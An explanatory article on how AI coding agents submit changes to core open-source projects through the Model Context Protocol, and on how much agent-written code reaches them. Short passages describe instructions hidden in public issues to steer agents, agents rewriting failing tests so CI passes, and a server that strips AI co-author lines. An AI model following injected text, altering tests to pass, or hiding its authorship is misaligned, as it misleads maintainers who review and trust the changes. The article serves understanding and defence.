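# AI agents, the Model Context Protocol and the security and upkeep of core open-source software

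## How changes get into the software that other software depends on

Open-source software is code that anyone may read, copy and change under the terms of its licence. Most programs contain a good deal of it, because developers build on libraries that other people have published instead of writing everything themselves. A package that a program needs in order to build or run is one of its dependencies, and all the software and users that receive a component in this way are downstream of it. Foundational components are libraries, tools and operating-system kernels with so much software downstream that a fault in one of them spreads widely.

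Most of these projects let strangers propose changes and rely on them to do so. AI coding agents, which plan, edit files, run tests and submit changes over many steps, now send proposals too. They often do this through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools. Their proposals go through a process designed for human contributors, which a small repair from 2023 illustrates.

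### One fix, from report to release

word-wrap is a small JavaScript library that breaks long text into lines of a given width. Versions before 1.2.4 contained a badly built regular expression (a pattern for searching text), which took far too long on certain inputs, so that an attacker who could feed text to a program might make it hang. The security company Wiz, in *CVE-2023-26115*, dates the disclosure of the flaw to 28 November 2022 and its publication to 22 March 2023. The title is the flaw's number in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities.

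Users of word-wrap discussed the flaw in an issue, an entry in a project's public list of bug reports and requests. A contributor with the account name aashutoshrathi then wrote a repair and recorded it as commits, each of which is one recorded change to a project's code. The repair was tiny. One commit in the pull request titled *fix* (2023) added eight lines to a single file and removed two, including a one-line update to the copyright year. A pull request is a proposal to add one or more commits to a project. It is accepted or closed by a maintainer, a person with the right to accept changes and publish releases.

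In many projects, continuous integration (CI) first builds the software with the proposed change and runs the project's tests, which catches problems the tests cover. Then a maintainer reviews the code. Review serves to prevent defects, keep code readable and spread knowledge of it among the people who work on it, according to earlier research summarized in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026). Reviewers also ask whether a change fits the project's conventions and architecture, consider the contributor's reputation and responsiveness, and may reject a correct change on these grounds. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites work on contributors who never got a pull request accepted. Common reasons were that somebody else had already made the change or that the change didn't fit the project's direction.

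If the maintainer is satisfied, they merge the pull request, which makes its commits part of the project. The maintainer of word-wrap did not merge its fix until 18 July 2023, almost four months after the flaw became public. While the fix was waiting, the contributor published a fork, a separately maintained copy that included the fix, under a new name on npm, the registry from which JavaScript developers install packages. The developers of optionator, a library that reads command-line options, switched to the fork. That mattered because ESLint, a widely used code checker, depends on optionator.

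Downstream developers install from the registry, so a merged fix reaches them only after someone with publishing rights puts a new version there. For word-wrap, that release was version 1.2.4. Its notes, reproduced in *Bump word-wrap from 1.2.3 to 1.2.4*, list four pull requests from three people, none of whom had contributed to word-wrap before. *Bump* is itself an example of the last step, pickup, in which a dependent project moves to the new version. Pickup can also be indirect. The pull request *chore* records that the developers of a tool called vip-cli got the fix through optionator and the fork. A developer on another project, which received word-wrap through ESLint, concluded that it was best to do nothing because optionator had already dealt with the problem.

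The ten changed lines were the quick part. What took months was getting a person with the right permissions to act on them.

### Which components count as foundational

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body under the Linux Foundation, has tried to put a number on this. Plate (2022), in *Apples and apples?*, defines criticality as a package's importance across the software ecosystem, judged by how many other packages depend on it. Nobody can count that directly for all software, so the foundation's working group on critical projects estimates it from public traces. The documentation of the Securing Critical Projects WG's *Criticality Score* describes a number between 0 and 1 that combines ten signals:

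| Signal | Weight | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Months since the project began | 1 | 120 |
| Months since its last update | −1 | 120 |
| Contributors | 2 | 5,000 |
| Organisations the contributors belong to | 1 | 10 |
| Commits per week over the past year | 1 | 1,000 |
| Releases in the past year | 0.5 | 26 |
| Issues closed in 90 days | 0.5 | 5,000 |
| Issues updated in 90 days | 0.5 | 5,000 |
| Comments per issue in 90 days | 1 | 15 |
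| Mentions of the project in commit messages | 2 | 500,000 |

The group uses the last signal as a proxy for the number of dependents, reasoning that developers tend to name a component when they update to a new version of it. It calls this "hack-ish", but the method works for languages such as C that have no central record of dependencies.

The Linux Foundation's *LF Open Source Index* writes the formula out. With S for a signal's value, T for its threshold and α for its weight:

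```
score = (1 / sum of α) × sum of [ α × log(1 + S) / log(1 + max(S, T)) ]
```

Each signal thus contributes a fraction of its weight, and the fraction reaches 1 at the threshold. The logarithm makes early gains count for most: 5,000 mentions, a hundredth of the threshold, already earn about 65% of that signal's weight. Kubernetes, a system for running applications across many machines, has 3,999 contributors and 454,393 mentions and scores 0.99. (The Linux Foundation's own worked example comes out at 0.841 because of a slip in the addition. The weights sum to 8.5, not 9.5, and the example should give 0.94.)

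The criticality score project's early list of the highest-scoring C projects had git, Linux, PHP, OpenSSL, systemd and curl near the top, as curl's lead developer reported in a blog post, *The critical curl* (2020). Few people would dispute those, but most of the ten signals measure how busy a project is, so a small library that somebody finished years ago can score low even if it is widely used. A ten-year-old library with one contributor, no update for five years, no recent issues and the full 500,000 mentions scores about 0.31.

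Plate's comparison suggests that this gap is real and not just a result of how the score is calculated. He used packages from Census II, a study of the open-source packages that commercial scanners found in companies' working applications in 2020. He computed scores for the 1,342 that he could trace to a GitHub repository. They averaged 0.45, and the lowest was 0.02. Few of their projects were in the score's top 200 for their language. Some of the mismatch may come from the age of the scan data, which favours older projects. But the score also cannot detect use inside private software, which is what Census II measured.

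Montazery, Mendoza and Edelsohn (2023) explain in *OpenSSF Securing Critical Projects Working Group* that the group's members chose their set of critical projects by discussion, drawing on the score, Census II and the results of security audits. Other sources use very different cutoffs. OpenSSF's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) counts 500,000 projects that receive a monthly score, the Linux Foundation intends to cover the top 10,000 in its index, and AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) treats about a million repositories as critical, based on OpenSSF's list. A finding about "critical open source" should therefore state how many projects it covers, because a list of a million repositories includes far more than the components whose failure would spread widely.

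### How few people look after them

*Weekend at Bernie's* (2026), an analysis of unmaintained packages, chose its set by use instead. It started from the packages with the most downloads and dependent repositories in sixteen package managers, which gave 8,606 packages in 5,874 repositories. It then looked for signs that somebody would respond to a problem, since a lack of recent commits may only mean that a library is finished. In 48.8% of the repositories there had been regular commits or a release within the year. Another 20.2% were dormant, with little development but somebody who still closed an issue or merged a change. The analysis classed 12.1% as dead, either because the owner had formally archived them or because nobody with the right to act had dealt with the issues or pull requests people filed. The remaining 18.9% had received no reports, so it is unknown whether anyone would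 respond to one.

Among the dead and dormant packages, 1,414 have only one account with publishing rights. In 156 of the dormant repositories, only one person with write access had been active in the past year. Several of the most depended-on dead packages are tiny npm utilities, each with three to five million dependent repositories.

Single maintainers are common among healthy packages too. Open Source Security (2025), a podcast and blog, found that about half of the roughly 13,000 npm packages with more than a million downloads a month have one maintainer. Of all 11.8 million projects in the same database, about 7 million have one maintainer, and the number is unknown for another 4 million. Single maintainers are rare only among the most downloaded packages, where nine of the ten npm packages with over a billion downloads have more than one. Foundational components therefore include both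 Kubernetes, with its thousands of contributors, and libraries that one person looks after in the evenings with no one else to review changes.

### Low-quality, unvetted and malicious changes

People who complain about bad contributions often conflate three properties that need different remedies. A low-quality change works badly or is hard to maintain. An unvetted change has not been examined by anyone competent. A malicious change is meant to do harm.

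word-wrap's release 1.2.4 supplies a mild case of the first without the other two. Along with the security fix, the maintainer accepted a pull request that removed the library's default indent, and so altered the output for any program that had relied on it. The next release put the indent back. Nothing suggests ill will, and somebody with the right to refuse the change had let it in. It was simply a mistake for that library.

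Plenty of sound code is published without review. If a sole maintainer corrects a typo in an error message and publishes the result, no second person has seen the change, but it is very probably fine. *Are your dependencies code reviewed?* (Imtiaz and Williams, 2022) traced the code in package updates back to its source repository and checked how much of it had been reviewed. In 52.5% of updates only part of the code had been, and 9.0% of packages had full review for every update in the data. In 20.1% of updates at least one file could not be traced to the repository. These figures probably overstate how carefully code is checked, because a reviewer who approves without reading leaves the same record as one who reads every line.

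Malicious code can be well written, as was the backdoor that an attacker planted in the xz compression library in 2024. It can also pass a competent review if the reviewer misses its purpose. Tests and style checks can reveal poor quality, but they do little against an attacker who makes sure the code passes them.

### What effort used to limit, and what it told reviewers

For most of the history of open source, contributing took enough effort that projects didn't need a rule to limit the number of proposals. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (2026) describes the mailing-list era, when a would-be contributor had to subscribe, learn the project's habits, format a patch correctly and argue for it. Pull requests and labels for beginner-friendly issues later removed much of that work, but contributors still had to understand the code well enough to change it. That took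 at least an evening, which limited how many changes a person could propose. Rahman and colleagues cite a study of popular GitHub projects in which casual contributors made up 48.98% of all contributors but accounted for 1.73% of commits. Each newcomer contributed little, and maintainers could keep up.

The effort of writing a patch also helped reviewers judge the contributor. Rahman and colleagues draw on signalling theory, which explains how people use visible cues to judge qualities they cannot see. A patch that handled the awkward case and followed local conventions was good evidence that a stranger understood the codebase, because there was hardly any other way to produce one. For *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026), researchers spoke to maintainers who could once tell from a flawed patch what its author had misunderstood and then teach them. One remembered enjoying such reviews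 because the mistakes showed "a genuine effort to learn". Time spent reviewing a poor first patch might also gain the project a regular contributor.

Effort had obvious faults as a filter. GitHub acknowledges that it shut out people with something to offer and selected for engagement without guaranteeing quality. It also let through some noise, as automated scanners were sending maintainers waves of dubious reports well before generative AI. It was weakest against malice, since someone motivated enough will do the work. But it worked fairly well at keeping the number of plausible-looking changes near the number that people could read.

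Reviewing outside contributions this way depended on a change taking at least roughly as much work to write as to check. *Your vibe coded slop PR is not welcome* (2025), a post on the blog of a co-founder of the forum software Discourse, describes AI-generated changes that took contributors seconds to create and will take maintainers many hours to review. GitHub's *What to expect for open source in 2026* describes a worse case, in which a contribution needs so much work that the maintainer could have written it faster from scratch. A polished description and a passing test run now take almost no effort to produce, so they no longer show that anyone understood the code. Reading the code takes as long as it did before, and many foundational components have only one person to do it.

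## How an agent uses the Model Context Protocol to submit a change

A language model on its own only produces text. To read a bug report or open a pull request, it needs other software to turn some of that text into actions on another system. Before MCP, every AI product did this in its own way, so connecting five AI applications to ten systems could take fifty separate integrations. GitHub's *MCP joins the Linux Foundation* calls this the n×m problem. With a shared protocol, each application and each system implements it once, which takes fifteen implementations in this example.

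David Soria Parra pitched the idea for MCP to Justin Spahr-Summers in the summer of 2024, and on 25 November Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, released it as open source. In December 2025 Anthropic donated MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the Linux Foundation that Anthropic co-founded with Block and OpenAI. Google, Microsoft, AWS, Cloudflare and Bloomberg support the fund. According to the MCP project's announcement, the fund's board handles money and admits new projects, while MCP's existing maintainers keep control of the protocol.

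Adoption has grown quickly by every available measure, though none of them counts pull requests. The announcement put monthly downloads of the official software kits for building MCP programs at more than 97 million, and *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) put them at over 700 million by November 2026. Downloads are a poor guide to the number of users because automated builds download the same package repeatedly. Tool calls are closer to actual use. ITmedia (2026), a Japanese technology outlet covering a talk by Soria Parra, put calls made through Claude at more than 1.2 billion a month in early 2026. *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) reports that calls from ChatGPT users in August were 98 times their January level.

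*A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* (Chidambaram, Dalle Lucca Tosi and Cabot, 2026) covers 33,319 MCP-related GitHub repositories that showed some activity or popularity, such as three stars or fifty commits. It found that 93.7% use MCP for another purpose, while the rest study, extend or secure the protocol. O'Reilly (2025) examined 2,874 servers and found that the most popular ones supported both reading and writing in all but two categories. GitHub's own server was among the ten with the most stars.

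### Host, client and server

The host is the application a person works in, such as the code editor VS Code or Claude Desktop. It runs one MCP client for each MCP server it uses, and each client handles the messages to and from its server. The server offers tools, which are named operations with defined inputs. GitHub runs an MCP server that hosts can reach over the internet, and developers can also run a copy on their own machines.

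MCP has had five versions, each named by date. Older explanations of the protocol usually begin with a handshake, in which the client and server exchanged `initialize` messages and then kept a session open. The current version, 2026-07-28, dropped the handshake and the session. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) changelog, every request now carries the protocol version and the client's capabilities, so a server doesn't have to keep information from earlier requests. A client can optionally send `server/discover` first to learn what the server supports. GitHub (2026) announced support for this version a few days before its release.

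The client then sends `tools/list`. The server replies with each tool's name, description and expected inputs, along with how long the client may reuse the list. The host passes this list to the model with the user's instruction. When the model's output includes a request for a tool, the client sends a `tools/call` request. The body of a call to read an issue through GitHub's remote server would look roughly like the example below. The headers of the web request repeat the protocol version, the method and the tool's name.

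```
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {
   "name": "issue_read",
   "arguments": {"method": "get", "owner": "example",
                 "repo": "wrap-text", "issue_number": 41},
   "_meta": {
     "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
     "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {}}}}
```

GitHub's server turns the tool call into a request to GitHub's ordinary programming interface (API) and returns structured data, as GitHub's *Why we open sourced our MCP server* explains. A result of type `complete` means the call is finished, and `input_required` means the server first needs something from the user, perhaps a confirmation. In that case, the host asks the user, and the client repeats the original call with the answer attached. Once a result is complete, the host adds it to the text the model is working from, and the model either requests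 another tool call or stops.

### From one sentence to an open pull request

Suppose a developer with no special rights in a small library, example/wrap-text, types into an editor, "Fix issue 41 in example/wrap-text and open a pull request." The issue reports a regular expression that hangs on certain inputs, much like the flaw in word-wrap. If the agent works only through GitHub's server, it might make the calls in the table below. The tool names come from the documentation GitHub (2026) published in June with version 1.4.0 of the server.

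The last column assumes a host that allows reads automatically and asks for approval before writes. *New MCP tools help platform teams scale automation* (GitLab, 2026) describes this as the default on GitLab, a rival hosting site. Other hosts may ask more often or never.

| Tool | Main inputs | What comes back | Human approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| `issue_read`, method `get` | Repository, issue number | The text of the report | No |
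| `issue_read`, method `get_comments` | The same | The discussion below it | No |
| `search_pull_requests` | Search words, repository | Pull requests that match | No |
| `get_file_contents` | Repository, path | A file, or a directory listing | No |
| `fork_repository` | Repository | The developer's own copy on GitHub | Yes |
| `create_branch` | The copy, a branch name | A separate line of work in the copy | Yes |
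| `push_files` | The branch, the path and content of each file, a commit message | A new commit | Yes, and the last chance to read the code before it is on GitHub |
| `create_pull_request` | Original repository, title, source and target branches, optional description | An open pull request | Yes, and the last chance before maintainers see it |
| `pull_request_read`, method `get_check_runs` | Pull request number | CI results | No |

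The agent can skip the comments, the search and the CI results. It then gets from the instruction to a pull request in six calls, and the developer doesn't have to open any files.

Code sent with `push_files` has not run anywhere unless the agent tested it first with another tool, usually a terminal that the host provides. GitHub's server can start CI workflows and fetch their logs, but it has no tool for trying out a change on the developer's machine.

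### Where mistakes get in

An agent fetches an issue's text and its comments with separate calls. If a maintainer has commented on issue 41 that the next release will remove the slow function, an agent that fetched only the text will repair code that the project is about to delete. The text may also be wrong. Users often describe a symptom accurately but guess wrong about its cause, and an agent that starts from that guess can change the wrong function.

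The agent likewise has only the parts of the project it asked for, which may not include the project's rules for contributors. By default, the server covers repositories, issues, pull requests, users and the developer's own profile, but leaves out GitHub Discussions, where a project may already have settled a design question. Decisions made on a mailing list or in a chat channel aren't on GitHub at all.

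`push_files` accepts test files like any other file. When a change breaks a test, an agent can fix the change or rewrite the test to match, and CI passes either way. Rewriting the test is sometimes right, because a deliberate change in behaviour needs new tests. The list of changed files shows the edit, but a reviewer who relies on the passing result will miss it. The tool also takes the full content of each file rather than a list of edits, so a model that reproduces a long file to change two lines may accidentally change others.

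Agents can submit duplicate changes because `create_pull_request` does not check for them. The tool has no input for the issue that a change addresses, and it works the same even if five other people have already submitted the same fix. To avoid this, an agent has to search first, but the search finds nothing if two people set their agents on the same issue in the same hour. Duplicate work was already a common reason for rejecting changes from human newcomers.

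These mistakes can all happen without bad intent. They lead to low-quality changes, or to good changes that nobody has vetted. A developer who reads the code before approving `push_files` would catch many of the mistakes.

### Settings that limit the agent

An agent acts on GitHub through someone's account, using a credential called a token. With the remote server, the user can sign in through OAuth, the system behind "sign in with" buttons, or supply a personal access token they created themselves. The local server's instructions call for a personal access token. Each classic token has scopes, which are broad categories of permission. GitHub advises users to grant as few scopes as possible and to keep separate tokens for separate projects.

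Scopes are too coarse to control contributions, though. The documentation lists the same scope, `repo`, for reading an issue, opening a pull request, deleting a file and merging. A token that lets an agent submit work therefore also covers merging it. The developer in the example can't merge because their account has no right to do so in example/wrap-text. A maintainer's account does, so a maintainer who connects an agent to a foundational component needs tighter limits than a stranger does.

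Those limits come from the choice of tools. In read-only mode the server offers no tool that changes anything, even one that the user has requested by name. This suits an agent that summarizes issues, but it rules out submitting. Users can also switch whole groups of tools on or off, or list single tools. A local server started with the following command can carry out the main steps of the trace but cannot merge a pull request or delete a file:

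```
github-mcp-server --tools issue_read,search_pull_requests,get_file_contents,fork_repository,create_branch,push_files,create_pull_request
```

The default tool set includes `merge_pull_request` and `delete_file`, so users who don't want an agent to have these tools must restrict the set themselves. A shorter list also makes the model less likely to pick the wrong tool, according to GitHub's *Overview of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*.

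An attacker can hide instructions to the agent in a public issue. Lockdown mode, which GitHub (2025) introduced for public repositories, therefore gives the agent only text from people who can already push code to the project. This is a heavy restriction for open source, because if an ordinary user filed issue 41, `issue_read` returns an error and the work ends at the first call. GitHub also scans tool calls for passwords and similar secrets and blocks them in public repositories, but the scan does not prevent leaks of other information (GitHub, 2025).

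The host can prompt the user for approval before it sends a call, and the server can do so during a call by returning `input_required`. The current specification lets a server do this only while it is handling a request from the client, so every server prompt traces back to something the user or the agent started (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The database company Supabase plans to use such prompts before a query that would delete data. When the agent is submitting code, somebody who approves `push_files` without reading the files lets an unvetted change through. Opening the pull request as a draft, which `create_pull_request` allows, gives the developer more time to read the complete change before asking maintainers to look at it.

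The person running the agent controls all of these settings, which protect that person's account and data fairly well. The maintainers of example/wrap-text cannot set them or know which ones were on.

### Other routes to the same pull request

An agent with access to a terminal doesn't need MCP to submit a change. It can copy the repository to the developer's machine, edit the files, run the tests, record a commit with git and push it, then open the pull request with GitHub's command-line program. This route lets the agent run the code before anyone else sees it, and git sends only the lines that changed. It also works for projects that don't take contributions through GitHub, such as the Linux kernel, whose developers send patches by email. The risks are different, because an agent using a terminal can do anything the user's account can do on that machine, and a list of permitted MCP tools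 doesn't restrict what the agent does there.

Assistants in code editors mix the two methods. They edit files and run tests on the developer's machine, and may use MCP only to read the issue or open the pull request.

Cloud agents run on the hosting company's computers. GitHub's version creates a branch, edits the code, runs tests and opens a pull request when it has finished (GitHub, 2025). A developer can start it from the website or through MCP, using the `assign_copilot_to_issue` tool on GitHub's server. The tool requires only the repository and an issue number. If the user has the necessary rights, that one call replaces most of the steps in the table above. The routes have since become even harder to tell apart. With the October 2026 release, developers can start a cloud session in one Copilot application and follow it in another, or control an agent on their own computer from a phone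 (GitHub, 2026).

MCP adds convenience more than new capabilities, since an agent with a terminal could send the same pull request without it. One server works with every compatible host, and the model receives a description of each tool in a standard form. GitLab (2026), which offers its own MCP server, argues that agents working directly with an API often guess at the right address and waste calls assembling an answer. That is plausible, but most servers are a thin layer over existing interfaces. Chidambaram and colleagues cite a study of 116 official servers in which 92% of the tools wrapped an API call.

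The maintainer usually can't tell whether a change came through MCP. A git commit stores the state of the files, the names of its author and committer, dates and a message, but it has no field for the software that sent it. `push_files` takes a free-text message and has no input for recording the use of MCP. Some coding agents add a disclosure line that names the AI tool, but the line doesn't show whether the change came through MCP, and it is easy to lose. A listing in Glama, a directory of MCP servers, describes a server that by default removes AI co-author lines from commit messages and AI-generated footers from pull requests. A missing line is therefore weak evidence that a person wrote the code. GitHub can presumably tell from its own logs which requests reached its remote server, but outsiders can count agents' contributions only from whatever traces the agents leave.

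## How much agent-written code reaches core projects

GitHub can count agents' work more completely than anyone else, because every pull request on the site passes through its servers. GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026), a yearly report on activity there, appeared on 28 October and covers the twelve months to 30 September. In that time developers and their agents made 34.3 billion commits, according to the summary in @IT, a Japanese technology outlet. They merged 1.3 billion pull requests, or about 3.5 million a day. Under30CEO's *Agentic Coding Boom* reproduces the comparison with earlier years:

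| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | 10.0 billion | 12.9 billion | 34.3 billion |
| Merged pull requests | 402 million | 538 million | 1.3 billion |

Commits thus rose about 2.7 times in a year. GitHub's previous report gave a much smaller figure for 2025, about 1 billion commits. @IT's *「Pythonを抜いた」 いま最も使用されている言語とは* notes that the activity figures in that report cover only public repositories unless GitHub states otherwise. The 34.3 billion covers all repositories, so comparing the two figures does not give a meaningful growth rate.

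Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code* gives monthly totals of 1.4 billion commits in April, 2.9 billion in August and 7.4 billion in September. If the other months followed the same trend, the year would total less than 30 billion, so GitHub probably counts monthly and yearly totals differently. Both sets of figures clearly show growth.

### What GitHub counts as an agent's pull request

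AI agents started 17% of pull requests on GitHub in March 2026 and more than 40% in September. The September total was 110 million, about six times the March number. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) describes these as pull requests that began with an AI agent's first draft. People may have rewritten those drafts, so the 40% doesn't measure how much of the code agents wrote.

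These numbers also imply that other pull requests multiplied. If 18 million were 17% of the March total, the remainder was about 90 million. The same calculation for September gives up to 165 million. Some of the growth may come from people who now work faster with AI help, and some from agents that GitHub failed to detect. GitHub leaves out spam, its own staff and bots it can identify.

Core projects also merge most pull requests with detected agent involvement. In February, they merged 83% of these within two weeks, compared with about 86% of other pull requests. By September, the share had risen to 90% for those with detected agent involvement and was still about 86% for the rest.

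Much of the 90% approval comes from people who set an agent to work on their own project and then accepted the result, rather than from independent reviewers. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) covers research by Maliha Noushin Raida and Daqing Hou, who sorted 25,264 agent pull requests from mid-2025 by who had handled them. In 78.9% of cases, a single developer did both the reviewing and the fixing. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026), a study of what happened when one AI model became unavailable, reports that about 70% of pull requests from the developers it covered went to their own repositories. GitHub's average is therefore a poor guide to how changes from strangers fare in core projects.

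Much of the activity is also in projects that no other software depends on. About 55% of all commits since June came from new repositories. Among repositories created in 2026, those with an agent configuration file averaged eight times as many commits as those without one. Most week-old projects have no dependents, so a count of core components has to leave them out.

### Two counts of core projects

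AI World counted the pull requests co-authored by agents such as Claude Code or Codex in its million critical repositories. Their share of all pull requests rose from 2% in October 2025 to 10% in May 2026. Their number grew sixfold between September and March.

Human-authored contributions in the same repositories rose from about 300,000 to 400,000 over a few months, then fell in each of the two months after March. AI World does not give the period for these totals, but they look monthly. If so, the million repositories received fewer than half a million pull requests a month, and more than half of the repositories received none. The 10% figure would then describe the busier part of the list, and may not hold for small, finished libraries maintained by one person.

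AI World has probably missed some agents' work, because co-author lines are easily lost. But it would count a pull request in full even if an agent had helped with only a small part of it.

*Who's Writing Open Source Code?*, by the analyst firm RedMonk, covers a much narrower set of fifteen widely used projects, five each with small, medium and large groups of contributors. RedMonk judged the importance of the medium and large projects mainly by how many packages depend on them, and used installation figures from Debian, a Linux distribution, for the small ones. Of about 24,000 commits in the first half of 2026, only dozens were marked as machine-written, which would be less than 0.4% even if there were ninety.

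RedMonk counted commits that had a co-author line naming an AI tool or listed an autonomous agent as the author. The co-author lines were more common. The firm calls the result a minimum because it cannot detect AI-generated code that people submitted as their own.

The sample has other limits, most of which RedMonk points out. It favours C projects because many critical small projects are written in C, and C developers may use agents less or differently. Projects had to be on GitHub for the whole period, which ruled out the database Postgres and the xz compression library. Two of the fifteen projects account for 73% of the AI-marked commits, and almost half have none. More than 80% of the commits in the medium group come from a single project, esp-idf, and the small group has fewer than a thousand commits in all. Adding or dropping one project that uses agents heavily could change the result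 severalfold, although it would probably stay low.

RedMonk's count also covers only accepted code, so a project that rejected a hundred agent-written pull requests looks the same as one that received none.

### Four kinds of trace

Both counts depend on agents leaving detectable traces. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) examined how much each kind of trace reveals. They searched the December 2024, October 2025 and April 2026 snapshots of World of Code, an archive of more than 180 million Git repositories. They sorted the traces into four types, and the examples below come from the earliest snapshot.

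| Type of trace | How the researchers searched for it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A bot account | The account's email address in the author field | OpenHands, an open-source agent: 7,972 commits |
| Text in the commit message | Standard phrases such as "Generated by Replit" | Replit, an app-building service: 385,668 commits |
| A tag on a person's name | Author names ending in "(aider)" | Aider, a terminal tool: 355 developers, 25,215 commits |
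| Only a configuration file | File names that a particular tool reads | Cursor, an AI code editor: 28,909 projects, no attributable commits |

The first type is the easiest to identify, because the agent works under its own name. The second and third appear when an agent works through a developer's account and adds a label to the commit message or the author name. In the fourth, a project contains instructions for an agent, but the commits look like any developer's.

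Researchers who search for only one type of evidence can miss nearly all of an agent's commits. Khosravani and Mockus found 28,154 commits by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in the October 2025 snapshot by looking up its bot account. When they also searched for the text that Claude Code puts in commit messages, the total rose to 850,157, so the first search had found only 3.3% of them. Claude Code ranked second among agents with both methods, but would have ranked fifth with the bot account alone.

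Even the larger number is a minimum, because developers can turn off the marks in an agent's settings file, as Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) explain in *Agentic Much?*.

False detections are a smaller source of error. Khosravani and Mockus checked 495 detections by hand. In the latest snapshot, every bot-account match they checked was correct, as were 90.5% of the message matches and 86.8% of the name tags. Configuration files were genuine in 92.0% of cases, but a file does not prove that anyone used the tool. Of 21,078 projects with a Claude configuration file, 36.4% had no commit with a Claude mark.

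Whether a study counts commits or pull requests matters as much as which trace it uses. Khosravani and Mockus compared their commit counts with AIDev, a separate collection of agents' pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025.

| Agent | Pull requests in AIDev | Commits in World of Code, to October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 814,522 | 843 |
| GitHub Copilot | 50,447 | 1,127,201 |
| Cursor | 32,941 | 0 |
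| Devin | 29,744 | 215,998 |
| Claude Code | 5,137 | 850,157 |

Codex is by far the largest agent by pull requests but almost absent from the commit counts. The researchers attribute this to how developers use the tools. Codex works in the cloud and delivers pull requests. Many projects "squash" these when merging, combining all the commits into one, which can remove the agent's mark. Claude Code usually runs on the developer's machine and commits directly, often without a pull request.

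The periods in the table do not match exactly, but the split remains over a matching period. For December 2024 to July 2025, commits revealed 7,102 repositories that used Claude Code, 79% of which were missing from the pull-request collection. But commits revealed only 37 of the 84,704 repositories where Codex had opened pull requests.

The two sources also differ on whether agents mainly add features or fix existing code. Devin, a commercial agent, appears in large numbers in both. New features made up 45% of its classifiable pull requests but 21% of its commits, while fixes made up 27% of the pull requests and 46% of the commits.

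### How 40%, 10% and under 1% can all be true

Several other counts fall between GitHub's figure and RedMonk's. Amplifying's *Agent Trends* (2026), which samples public pull requests, put the agent-marked share at 32.5% up to 27 September. Conffab's *damn claude, that's a lot of commits* (2026) attributed about 5% of public commits in mid-March to AI tools. Robbes and colleagues instead estimated that 22.20% to 28.66% of 128,018 projects had adopted a coding agent by February 2026.

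| Source | Repositories | Unit | Period (2026) | Agents' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | All, public and private | Pull requests | September | Over 40% |
| Amplifying | Sample of public ones | Pull requests | To 27 September | 32.5% |
| Robbes and colleagues | 128,018 projects | Projects with a trace | To February | 22.20–28.66% |
| AI World | About a million critical ones | Pull requests | May | 10% |
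| Khosravani and Mockus | Projects with at least one AI commit | Commits | March | 6.7% |
| Conffab | Public ones | Commits | Mid-March | About 5% |
| RedMonk | 15 infrastructure projects | Commits | January to June | Under 1% |

Some of the gap between 40% and 10% exists because the counts come from different months. GitHub's own share was 17% in March, so it was probably well below 40% in May.

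The two figures also cover different sets of repositories. GitHub's total includes private company code and new personal projects, where the person who runs the agent can also merge its work. AI World's list excludes most of these. Agents' share of pull requests varies with the repositories chosen. In a sample of public repositories created since 2022, which GitHub sorted by industry, the share was highest in construction, at about 9%.

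Use is also uneven between projects of the same kind. Raida and Hou found that the median repository with at least 100 stars had one or two agent pull requests in three months. Those with one to five contributors averaged 50.2, however, because a few developers ran agents very heavily. The global share of agent-written changes can therefore be high even when a typical established project rarely receives one.

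The share also depends on whether pull requests or commits are counted. In March, agents started 17% of pull requests on GitHub, while about 5% of public commits carried a mark from an AI tool. The two figures also cover different sets of repositories, but a gap is to be expected because many commits never go through a pull request, and a maintainer may squash an agent's twenty commits into one.

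Finally, an agent's commit can be identified from the published history only if it still carries a mark showing that an agent wrote it. RedMonk had only that history to use, whereas GitHub may be able to recognise an agent from its own records.

For example, suppose a core library receives 100 pull requests in a month, and 10 of them name an agent as co-author. AI World's method gives 10%. The maintainers merge 60 of the other 90 and 4 of the 10, squashing each into one commit, and the co-author line naming the agent survives in only one of the 4. They also push 140 commits of their own. One of the 204 new commits is therefore marked, so RedMonk's method gives 0.5%. If all four lines had survived, it would still give only 2%. In the same month, developers' own new repositories receive 200 pull requests, 110 of them started by agents. Across all 300 pull requests, agents started 120, or 40%.

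The three numbers serve different purposes. A figure like AI World's is useful to a maintainer who wants to know how many agent-assisted changes to expect, because it counts proposals. RedMonk's is closer to what downstream users install, though it is best treated as a minimum. GitHub's helps in judging how common the tools have become among developers in general. None of them measures whether changes were low-quality, unvetted or malicious.

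The figures also change quickly, and sometimes fall. Amplifying's figure for its sampled pull requests up to 31 October was 21%, about a third lower than five weeks earlier. A change in the sample or in the marks agents leave seems a more likely cause than a sudden loss of interest, particularly as the tracker is still a preview.

Differences in definition can affect the counts even more than differences in timing. ETN's *Microsoftin data* reports that Microsoft, which owns GitHub, counted 2.3 million agent-linked pull requests in the first quarter of 2026, up from 83,000 ten months earlier. If that is a monthly figure, GitHub's count for March is about eight times as large. Microsoft's count of pushes for the quarter is also a small fraction of GitHub's, which suggests that Microsoft's data covered a narrower set of repositories.

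### Does MCP itself raise the number of commits?

The claim that coding agents lead developers to make more commits is separate from the claim that MCP does. MCP and agent-written code spread over the same two years, but that overlap alone does not show that the protocol caused the growth.

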